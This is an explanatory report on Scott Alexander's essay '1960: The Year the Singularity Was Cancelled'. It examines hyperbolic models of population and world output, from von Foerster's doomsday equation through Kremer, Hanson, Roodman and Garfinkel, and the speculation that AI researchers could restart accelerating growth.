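# "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" and hyperbolic models of growth

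## What the essay argues

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* is an essay about the long-run growth of the world's population and economy. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, published it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 22 April 2019. He argues that population and output grew at an ever faster rate for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached infinity in the early 21st century, and that this acceleration ended around 1960, when population growth fell behind the trend. He adds that artificial intelligence might restart the acceleration. Alexander labelled the essay, especially its second half, "very speculative". He credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had written about the same growth record in 2017.

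### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Savings at 2% interest double about every 35 years, whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a million. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Alexander explains the difference with an invented population. It starts at 100 million in AD 1 and takes 1,000 years to double, and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares his figures with those for an exponential population that has the same starting size and first doubling time. It treats AD 1 as year 0 to keep the numbers round.

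| Year | Years left until 2000 | Hyperbolic population | Exponential population |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 2,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1000 | 1,000 | 200 million | 200 million |
| 1500 | 500 | 400 million | 283 million |
| 1750 | 250 | 800 million | 336 million |
| 1875 | 125 | 1,600 million | 367 million |

In every row, the years left multiplied by the hyperbolic population come to 200 billion. One formula therefore generates the whole example:

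N = 200 billion / (2000 − year)

Here N is the population. As the year approaches 2000, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. The doubling times give the same date. They add up to 2,000 years (1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit in before the year 2000. The exponential population has reached 400 million by then, and it keeps doubling every thousand years without ever becoming infinite.

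Differentiating the formula gives an annual growth rate of N divided by 200 billion, so the rate rises in proportion to population. It is 0.05% for 100 million people and 0.8% for 1.6 billion.

A hyperbolic formula's singularity is the date at which it reaches infinity. No real population can be infinite, so a formula for population must fail by then. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to historical population estimates and put the singularity at Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

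### The six premises

The argument relies on the concept of a Malthusian regime, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until it has absorbed any gain in output, leaving income per head near subsistence. A better plough, for example, leads to more farmers who are no richer than their grandparents. The economist J. Bradford De Long measures how tight this limit was in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (2014), Equitable Growth's expanded reprint of his 1998 paper. He estimates that pre-industrial populations with ample food grow by about 2.5% a year, roughly doubling every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. From 5000 BC to 1345, the world's population grew by 0.07% a year. De Long concludes that resources were barely more than enough to keep the population from falling.

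The demographic transition is the historical fall in death rates and then in birth rates, after which richer societies have fewer children. Alexander imagines couples who consider the cost of college and the difficulty of maternity leave, then decide to stop at 2.5 children, "or just get a puppy instead".

With these terms in place, his argument runs as follows.

1. World population grew hyperbolically until 1960. Alexander takes this from von Foerster's paper and notes the irony that the year of its publication was also the last year in which its equation held. From 1961 population left the curve, and he expects it to level off by the end of the 21st century.

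2. Population grew this way because people produce ideas and ideas support more people. Alexander starts from a paradise with unlimited food, where one couple's descendants double every generation and number 18 quintillion after 64 generations. He then imagines an island with coconuts for 100 people, where the population stays at 100 for ever. Real populations do neither, because inventions raise the number of people the land can feed: better coconut farming might support 200 islanders, and fishing might support thousands. If the population is always at its limit, and extra hands add nothing to the harvest, it grows exactly as fast as productivity does. If each person also has some fixed chance of making a useful discovery, productivity grows faster the more people there are. The economist Michael Kremer built a formal model of this population-ideas feedback in 1993.

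3. World output followed the same kind of curve, with no break at the Industrial Revolution. An ordinary chart of world output is flat for millennia and then shoots up, which looks like a new era beginning around 1800. Christiano's reply is that a hyperbola has just this shape, and that a single equation produces both the flat stretch and the steep one. On this view the Industrial Revolution changed what growth was spent on. Extra output had turned into extra people, and now it turned into extra income per head, while total output stayed on its old path. David Roodman tested the idea of a single accelerating path in a 2020 paper for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation.

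4. The acceleration stopped around 1960 because population growth left the curve. Output depends on population and productivity, productivity depends on technology, and technology depends on population, so Alexander traces the whole process back to the number of people. He allows for some slippage. Most inventions come from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off earlier than the world's. A rising share of people become researchers, but the easy discoveries run out. He therefore expects technology and population to match only roughly, on the scale of orders of magnitude. If they do match, slower population growth in the advanced countries should bring a relative economic stagnation too, a forecast to which he attaches a "maybe".

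5. Machines did not replace the missing people, because machines such as tractors cannot invent. Alexander describes the tractor as an attempt to enlarge the effective population faster than births could. It worked for ploughing. But people had also been the source of new technology, and a society that makes tractors instead of people gets more output without getting more inventors. Growth then continues at a steady rate and no longer speeds up.

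6. AI could turn money into researchers and restart the acceleration. Under the Malthusian regime money bought food, food supported more people, and some of those people made discoveries. If AI systems can do research, money can buy researchers directly, and their discoveries bring in the money for more of them. Alexander does not require the AI to be much smarter than a human. He does require that the computing power available for research keep rising with the money spent on it. Tom Davidson later examined the prospect of such growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy.

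AI that only assists human researchers may not meet the requirement about spending. One reader commented that AI would raise human researchers' productivity long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth, because if one AI doubles a researcher's progress, giving the researcher two AIs will not triple it. Even if AI does the research itself, he presumes that some other bottleneck would eventually stop the process, though "things could get very strange before that happens".

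These premises need different kinds of test. Better estimates could overturn the premises about the shape of the population curve, the shape of the output curve and the date at which growth stopped accelerating. The essay also claims that ideas drove population growth, that a shortfall of people ended the acceleration, and that machines failed to make up for the shortfall because they cannot invent. These are claims about causes, and a curve can fit the data closely without establishing them. Only the premise about AI concerns the future, and it relies on the causal claims. If a shortage of researchers did not end the acceleration, there is less reason to think that artificial researchers would bring it back.

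### England, plague and the year 1650

Parts of Europe had incomes above subsistence well before the Industrial Revolution, which seems to conflict with the Malthusian account. Alexander attributes this to plague. The Black Death killed so many people in the 14th century that the survivors grew richer by taking over the land of the dead. Malthusian theory predicts that such gains last only until the population recovers, and Alexander says this is what happened in southern Europe. In northern Europe, the population did not recover. He says the reason is unclear but offers two possible explanations. One, for which he quotes the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, is that women in the north-west married later and had fewer children. The other is that the plague kept returning, with outbreaks in England in 1361, 1369 and 1375 after the one in 1348–49.

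In Alexander's reading of the English record, population and income then moved in opposite directions for three centuries. The population fell and income per head rose between 1350 and 1450, then the population began to recover and incomes fell between 1450 and 1550. Incomes jumped around 1560, close to a severe epidemic in 1563, then fell again until 1650 as the population grew. Strictly speaking, England had not yet escaped the Malthusian regime, since it was richer only because disease kept its population down. From about 1650 population and income began to rise together, although the population did not grow between 1660 and 1700, a period that included the Great Plague of 1665.

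Christiano explains the change as a consequence of hyperbolic growth. Output on a hyperbolic curve grows at a rising rate, but the birth rate has a limit. A woman can have at most one child every nine months, and infant deaths, infertility and the choice to delay children make the practical limit much lower. Once technology advances faster than the population can grow, people can no longer multiply quickly enough to use up the gains, so income per head has to rise.

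This does not explain why the escape came in England and Holland. Alexander runs through the usual suggestions: scarce labour that forced people to invent machinery, the riches and empty land of America, the Protestant work ethic, the printing press. He finds them all plausible, but asks how they fit with the claim that total output never left its expected path, and he leaves the question open. Britain's own output resembles a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850 in his account, with plague spoiling the fit before and the demographic transition ending it after. (A few lines later he has the British trend petering out around 1900.)

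### The graphs and their author's doubts

The essay's central graph plots how long the world economy took to double from each date against the number of years between that date and 2020, both on logarithmic scales. Hyperbolic growth is easy to recognise on such a graph. In the invented population above, the doubling time is always exactly half the years left until 2000, so the points fall on a sloping straight line. Exponential growth would produce a level one. Alexander sees a near-perfect sloping line through history until about 1960 and a level one afterwards. He writes that an Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with the right methods could each have extended the line and arrived at the early 21st century, with the predicted date shifting by a century or two at most.

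Alexander linked to the source of his figures but didn't name it in the text. A reader, Robert Jones, identified it in the comments as De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), which gives several series for world output. The graph uses the one De Long calls "ex-Nordhaus", which leaves out an adjustment made in his preferred series. That adjustment, based on an idea from the economist William Nordhaus, adds a fourfold increase in output per head since 1800 to reflect the arrival of new kinds of goods.

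De Long's "ex-Nordhaus" series shows the pattern Alexander describes. World output took about 570 years to double from the year 1000, 77 years from 1800 and just under 40 from 1900. It took about 15 years from both 1950 and 1960, and about 20 from 1970. Alexander says growth has been a constant 2% a year since 1960, but in De Long's figures that is the rate for output per head. Total output grew by nearly 4% a year between 1960 and 2000.

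Jones also objected that it was circular to use the graph as evidence that economic growth depends on population, because De Long had no output data from before 1820 and had inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Alexander agreed that the graph alone could not prove this. He replied that he had meant to argue that output looks hyperbolic until 1960, and that this would make sense under models one might accept from reasoning alone, since population behaves the same way.

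He had stated other doubts in the essay. He called the year 2020 on the horizontal axis an arbitrary choice, made so that a logarithmic scale would work. Replying to a critic on LessWrong, an online forum where the essay also appeared, he offered a version by Christiano that has the size of the economy on that axis instead of the date and shows the same pattern. He described a second graph, of doubling times for income per head, as "really sketchy". Incomes before 1650 kept rising and falling back, and he had removed the falls and plotted only how fast incomes rose.

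Alexander's strongest reservation concerns the Industrial Revolution. He liked the idea that it was no departure from the trend, but admitted that the case for it rests on judging by eye graphs that had gone through "a lot of weird transformations", and on dismissing many outliers. When he plotted British output and British income per head more plainly, he found it much less obvious that only income per head had left its earlier trend. The economist Robin Hanson offers a rival account, which divides the same history into a sequence of exponential phases. Alexander told a reader that he had planned to include Christiano's rebuttal of this account, but left Hanson out because he couldn't understand much of the rebuttal.

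## The population curve and when it broke

Alexander takes his first premise, that world population followed a hyperbola until 1960, from *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. His second premise, that population grew this way because people produce ideas, comes from elsewhere, since *Doomsday* explains the curve differently.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until food runs short, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the reverse for humans and let the growth rate rise as a power of population:

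growth rate = a·N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a and k are constants. The yearly increase is the growth rate times N, or a·N^(1 + 1/k), and solving that equation gives

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t is the date, t0 is the singularity and K stands for (k/a)^k. The growth rate at any date is then k/(t0 − t). If k is 1, this is the formula for Alexander's invented population, and growth is exactly proportional to N.

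"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" used least squares to fit the constants to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K at 179 billion and k at 0.99. The method did not require k to be so close to 1. The typical error was about 7%.

N doubles when the time left shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k), so each doubling uses up a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/k) of the time left. With k at 0.99, that fraction is 0.5035. The article prints 0.445, which does not follow from its own formula. In 1960, with 67 years left, the doubling time is 34 years using the correct figure and 30 years using the printed one.

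The authors also claimed that Charlemagne could have dated the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Alexander's remark about the Egyptian, the Roman and the Victorian echoes this. The article contains no working for the claim, but it is easy to try. If k is 1, population multiplied by the time left is constant, so two estimates are enough to fix the date:

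t0 = (N2·t2 − N1·t1) / (N2 − N1)

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists more recent estimates, which for these centuries come from a 1978 historical atlas. They put world population at 610 million in 1700 and 900 million in 1800. From these, Napoleon would have calculated (900 × 1800 − 610 × 1700) / 290, which is 2010, only 17 years early. Had he started from AD 1, with 170 million people, he would have got 2219. Charlemagne, with 220 million people in 800, would have got 3517 starting from AD 1 and 1883 starting from 500 BC. Fitting a curve to many points gives steadier results than using two, and von Foerster and his colleagues had other estimates. Still, it is hard to see how Charlemagne could have relied on getting within 300 years of 2027.

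The hyperbola fits the first millennium poorly. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1, but by only 0.04% a year over the next thousand years, when on a hyperbola the rate should have risen. The 1960 curve also starts too low. It gives 95 million people for AD 1, which is 44% below Kremer's figure, and it is still 30% too low in the year 1000. Between 1650 and 1960 it stays within about 11%. The 7% error therefore describes the fit to the estimates available in 1960, not to Kremer's later figures.

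### What von Foerster wanted

The margin of error on the singularity's date runs from 2021 to 2032, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs, so naming a particular Friday was purely for show. It is less clear how much else in the article was for show. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern 2026) describes how he never broke character. When *Science* sent him a letter that he took for criticism, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it quickly when he learned that the letter was also a joke.

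"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" contains a real proposal. It predicts that technology will go on feeding everyone, so famine will not stop the growth and our descendants will be "squeezed to death" instead. People would have to install a "peoplo-stat", which would work like a thermostat and hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The article mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the suggestions then in circulation. MacEachern finds it unclear whether the proposal meant birth control or coercion. Von Foerster's papers do include a letter from a woman in Nova Scotia who wanted the law to let women have only the children they chose, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

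As the predicted date approached, *Science* published Javier Birchenall's retrospective, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the modelling innovation, early successes and final failure of von Foerster's article, but objects that von Foerster never believed in the date. Rocha, whose early career von Foerster supported, once asked him about it. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed rule is hopeless for predicting a system that adapts, and to urge people to act before finite resources forced a limit on them. The article's subtitle supports this reading because it is conditional: population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown".

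Cohen's own criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is a little unfair, because the article does discuss smaller families. But von Foerster and his colleagues thought a control mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and they did not foresee that parents would choose small families on their own as they grew richer.

### From coalitions to inventors

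Von Foerster and his colleagues based their argument on communication, whereas Alexander bases his on individual inventors. They argued that creatures that cannot communicate compete with one another for food, while creatures that can will form coalitions until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so it copes better with hazards and can improve its living conditions. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, sums up the point of their article as human creativity and ingenuity, but their argument does not involve individual inventors.

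Inventors come from Kremer, who derived the hyperbola from three assumptions. The first is about farming on a fixed amount of land:

output = A·N^a

A is the level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Output per head is A·N^(a−1), which falls as the population rises.

The second assumption is the Malthusian regime. Kremer's simple version has population adjust at once, so income never leaves subsistence and A has to stay in proportion to N^(1−a). If a is two-thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, and a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people. In growth rates:

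growth rate of N = growth rate of A / (1 − a)

Alexander's coconut island is the case in which a is zero.

Kremer's third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if a hundred do, so twice as many people produce twice the rate of progress:

growth rate of A = g·N

where g is research productivity per person. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

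growth rate of N = g·N / (1 − a)

This is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1. The two theories lead to the same curve, so a good fit cannot show which of them is right.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer compared population with its subsequent growth rate over 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, close to the 0.53 or so that the 1960 curve implies for that year. The line passed through zero, as it should if growth is proportional to population. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Recent intervals dominate that result, so Kremer also weighted each interval by its length. The slope fell only slightly, to 0.50, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. Three other sets of historical estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

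The early population figures are little better than guesses. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an underestimate at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. The broad contrast between periods hardly depends on precise figures. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The evidence for acceleration over such long spans looks solid, but the record of the last three thousand years is much less smooth than a hyperbola.

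Technology might also have sped up by itself, with population following. To rule this out, Kremer looked at regions that had lost contact with one another. This also bears on an objection from readers of Alexander's essay that ideas depend on contact between populations, so the world's total population means little if half the world has never met the other half. Contact can be very slow in Kremer's model, and fire, iron tools and the domestic dog had thousands of years to spread. Regions with no contact should each have followed their own curve, and those that started with more people should have pulled ahead.

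Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer assumed all four began with the same population density, so the larger ones had more people. He then chose the feedback strength that gives the right density for the Old World in 1500, and used it to calculate the densities of the other three.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's calculation |
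|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang. Kremer puts the odds of that ranking arising by chance at 1 in 24. The magnitudes fit less well. The calculated density for the Americas is about a sixth of the real one, and the feedback has to be about six times as strong as in his world regressions. Kremer suggests several causes, including differences in land quality and an underestimate of the starting population. With only four regions, it is also hard to rule out other advantages of a large landmass, such as more species to domesticate.

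Tasmania lends some support to the readers' objection, since its people once made bone tools and then lost the skill. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer concedes that small societies may stagnate or disappear if societies can forget technology, though he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

Other readers objected, correctly, that the yearly increase need not follow the square of population. But if the increase is proportional to N^p, any p above 1 still sends population to infinity at a finite date, while p = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. Kremer's four estimates of p range from 1.9 to 2.4. Even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, p falls only to about 1.67 in his model. The date depends on p, which is another reason not to take 2026 too seriously.

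### When population left the curve

Alexander writes that population left the curve from 1961. The table sets the 1960 equation beside what happened.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Real growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.05 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
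| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6.2 | 3.7 | about 1.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.9 | 14.4 | under 1 |

The real populations for 1960 and 1990 are Kremer's, and the 1975 figure is interpolated from his totals for 1970 and 1980. Real growth in the first three rows is the average for the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s respectively. The growth rate for 2000 comes from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which uses UN data. Growing from 1990 at a rate between that one and the 1.8% of the 1980s, the population would have reached 6.0 to 6.4 billion by 2000. The 2020 figure is estimated by working back from the UN (2024) figure of 8.2 billion for 2024.

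In 1960 the world's population was larger than the equation predicted, and the gap grew to about 13% by the mid-1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, since population was then about 8% above the curve.

The growth rate had fallen behind the curve's by that time. It peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, while the curve's rate kept rising and overtook it around 1974. Population itself was still above the curve then, so it took longer to drop below. If it grew at any rate between 1.2% and 1.8% a year after 1990, it fell below the curve between 1993 and 1995. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end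 on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says it held until the 1990s. For July 2026, the equation gives about 480 billion people, while StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a UN-based projection of 8.3 billion.

Alexander's claim about 1961 is therefore wrong by more than thirty years if it refers to the size of the population, but nearly right if it refers to acceleration, since the growth rate fell after 1963 while the population kept rising. Acceleration is also what matters for his graph of doubling times, because they stop shrinking when the growth rate peaks.

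Just before the trend broke in the early 1960s, population was growing faster than the curve implied. Medicine, sanitation and better food had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, so population grew by 1.8% a year in the 1950s, compared with 1.4% on the curve. Part of the later slowdown was the end of this surge. Using data up to 1990, Kremer found little statistical evidence of a break at 1970 when he weighted the intervals by length, but he did find evidence of one without the weights. The break has since become clear, and the UN now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

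A fuller version of Kremer's model produces such a break without any outside shock. As in Christiano's account of the escape from subsistence, income per head rises once technology outpaces population. Kremer assumes, from studies of fertility, that population growth increases with income among the poor and decreases with it among the rich. Rising income therefore speeds up population growth at first and eventually slows it. In his simple research equation, however, the rate of technological progress depends on the size of the population, regardless of how fast it is growing, and the world now has nearly three times as many people as in 1960.

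## Whether world output followed one accelerating curve

World output is population multiplied by income per head, so it can keep accelerating when population growth falls behind, as long as incomes rise fast enough to compensate. Alexander's third premise is that output stayed on one accelerating curve through the Industrial Revolution and until about 1960.

### One curve or a few steps

Christiano set out this view in a 2017 blog post, "Hyperbolic growth". If growth has always depended on the size of the economy and a good deal of luck, then it was faster in 1850 than in 1500 because the economy was bigger, and the Industrial Revolution needs no separate explanation.

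*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the same history into a few long phases, each with its own constant growth rate. Suppose an old economy doubles every 900 years, and a new sector a thousandth of its size doubles every 15. For the first century, hardly anyone measuring total output would notice the new sector. After 150 years, it has grown a thousandfold and is nearly as big as the rest of the economy. From then on, the whole economy grows at roughly the new sector's rate. The table gives the phases in Hanson's preferred version, from his May 2000 revision.

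| Phase | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because the shift from farming to industry is very gradual in the best fit of Hanson's equations, which allow old and new phases to help or hinder each other. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, which he took to be a point partway through the shift.

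Both accounts allow growth to speed up over the 18th and 19th centuries, but they disagree about the thousands of years before that. A hyperbola requires growth to have sped up throughout the farming era, whereas Hanson's model keeps it at one steady rate until a new mode of growth took over.

Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favors Hanson's curve, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Prediction is a fairer test. Using only data up to 1900, a version with four phases predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and output grew 37-fold. But the version in the table predicted only 22-fold growth, and the four-phase version needs an extra phase, with a doubling time of 58 years, that Hanson finds hard to interpret.

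### Roodman's model

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gave the single curve its most careful test. He used estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, GWP rises from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion. His equation is

growth rate of GWP = s·Y^B

where Y is GWP, and s and B are constants. This has the same form as the 1960 equation for population, in which B was very nearly 1, and any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by 46% each time output doubles. As before, the growth rate at any date follows from the time left:

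growth rate = 1 / (B × years left until the singularity)

On a graph with logarithmic scales for both gross world product and the years left until 2047, the points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations from it. The line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

A smooth curve cannot account for shocks such as the Black Death or the Great Depression, which have lasting effects in this model because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman therefore added a random disturbance at every instant, using stochastic calculus, which financial economists use to price options. This also helped with the uneven spacing of the data, in which the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine. He also hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

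World output did not follow one accelerating curve. Simulations of the fitted equation that start from real gross world product in 2019 reach infinity in 2047 at the median, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that they never reach infinity is 1 in 10^69. These odds account for random variation, but they assume that the equation and the fitted values of its constants are right.

Simulations that start in 10,000 BC vary far more. Their median singularity is in 1527. Among the first twenty, one took off before 3000 BC and others still had not done so by AD 5000. For an Egyptian to extend the line to the early 21st century, as Alexander supposes, they would have needed to know how chance would affect growth over the next few thousand years.

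### Where the model goes wrong

Roodman then checked how well the model predicts. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. The real figure for 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95% of the paths. He repeated this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would scatter evenly between 0 and 100%, and a high one would be no more likely to follow another high one than a low one.

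The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data by then included the fast growth of the preceding decades. If the model were correct, there would be about a 1% chance of three such results in a row somewhere among the 14. The four results from 1990 onwards were all surprisingly low.

Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, which counts against the essay's claim that the Industrial Revolution doesn't show up in the trend. A defender could answer that the model treats each shock as independent of the last, while real good fortune comes in long runs. That may be true, but if the single curve needs a century-long run of good luck, the claim that there was no break is much weaker than the one Alexander found provocative.

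The results support his claim about 1960 better. On the curve that ends in 2047, each doubling takes about 32% of the time left. The table compares those doubling times with the actual ones, taken from De Long up to 1970 and from Roodman for 2000.

| Starting year | Doubling time on the curve (years) | Real doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 330 | about 570 |
| 1800 | 78 | 77 |
| 1900 | 47 | just under 40 |
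| 1950 | 31 | about 15 |
| 1960 | 28 | about 15 |
| 1970 | 24 | about 20 |
| 2000 | 15 | 19 |

In 1950 and 1960, world output was doubling almost twice as fast as the curve implied. Its growth stopped speeding up around then, as Alexander says, but was still so much faster than the curve's that it fell below the curve's rate only towards the end of the century. Population followed much the same pattern.

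Some of that lead came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson points out that growth in the richest economies had stopped accelerating by about 1900. The turning point in world output around 1960 may therefore mark the peak of this catch-up more than a change in how fast people were inventing things.

Davidson also noticed that the model predicted growth of about 7% in 2020. With 27 years left, the formula above gives 1 / (0.55 × 27), or 6.7%. The pandemic made 2020 an unfair test, but output had grown by only about 3.7% a year since 2000. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund put world growth for 2024 at 3.3%, compared with the model's prediction of nearly 8%.

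This error arises because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy, without directly accounting for recent growth rates. Unadjusted, the model gives a median date of 2043 for growth reaching 30% a year. When Davidson made it start from 3.5% growth, that date moved to about 2075. Starting from 2%, closer to the recent rate in rich countries, moved it to 2110 or later. These results show how much the early date depends on growth that hasn't happened, though Davidson doesn't present them as better forecasts, since the recent past may have been unusually slow.

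### Reading the infinity

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate before that point. In the equations, for instance, innovations spread around the world instantly, while real ones take time. Such delays are enough to rule out infinite output, but not very large output.

He also studied models to see where the tendency to explode comes from. In these models, output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, and people reinvest part of the output in all four. Suppose each input starts at 1 and output is 1. If the first three double, output doubles, and if technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, each input then rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

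When Roodman added natural resources that production depletes, output in the same model exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could shoot up or crash. This claim is more modest than a prediction of explosion in 2047, and it doesn't depend on the model fitting to within 16 years.

### What the early figures are worth

Roodman's starting figure for world output, in 5000 BC, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of the income each person needed for subsistence. De Long's estimates also start from population, as Hanson explains. Before about 1800, the world output curve is therefore roughly the population curve converted into dollars, so the circularity that a reader found in Alexander's graph affects Roodman's as well.

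The population figures are shaky. *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) reports that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson, whose account relies on early data as much as anyone's, calls the evidence on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

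Garfinkel also asked whether the figures show acceleration even if they are accurate. He fitted an equation like Roodman's to population from 10,000 BC, adding one data point at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, he couldn't distinguish the exponent from zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. With data up to 1700, the exponent's plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer intervals more weight made the exponent positive, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

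Fitting the equation to all the data gives a clearly positive exponent. Garfinkel shows why this proves little by inventing a history in which output is flat until 1700 and then grows at a steady 2%. The fitted exponent is positive there too, even though growth jumps once and never accelerates gradually. A few modern data points can therefore be enough to produce the result.

The graphs also make uneven growth in the distant past hard to see. When the time axis is logarithmic and counts back from 2047, the thousand years before 2037 take up about two-thirds of the width, and the 11,000 years before those are squeezed into the rest, with thousands of years reduced to a few dots near one edge. In Alexander's graph of doubling times, a doubling that was complete by 2020 can't have taken longer than the years between its start and 2020, so every such point has to lie on or below a sloping line,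 however output actually grew.

Plotting growth against the size of the economy removes the end date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* does this with De Long's figures and finds a steady trend, in which each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 41% to 68%. Roodman's estimate of 46% falls within that range. Hanson drew a similar graph from a closely related series and saw distinct steps instead. The better axes don't settle the disagreement, because there are too few reliable data points between the steps.

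### The replies

Replying in the comments under Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much, and his own calculation depends heavily on them. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the 10,000 years before AD 1 would have multiplied it by 13,000. The usual estimates for those 10,000 years, from 4 million people to 170 million, give a factor of only about 42, so growth must have sped up. But if the population in AD 1 was much larger than estimated, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100 and most of the acceleration disappears.

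Christiano didn't accept that this favours separate phases. A three-phase model has more parameters to adjust, so it should have to fit much better before we believe it, and he thinks it fits very badly after 1500, where the data are best. Growth rose through those centuries without an obvious step. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over a few hundred years would look like that too. The period also began with a one-time boost to food production, when potatoes and maize from the Americas let Old World farmers feed more people on poor land.

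They also differ over why Britain industrialised first. If more people mean more ideas, China should have had a large advantage, since it had something like thirty times Britain's population and comparable technology. Yet Garfinkel finds that economic historians nearly all agree China was not close to industrialising. He thinks some barrier to growth fell in Britain, perhaps when cheap coal and high wages made it worth inventing machines. Christiano thinks a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China is noise of the kind Roodman's model predicts. That may be right, but a theory with error bars of 500 years can't explain much about the Industrial Revolution.

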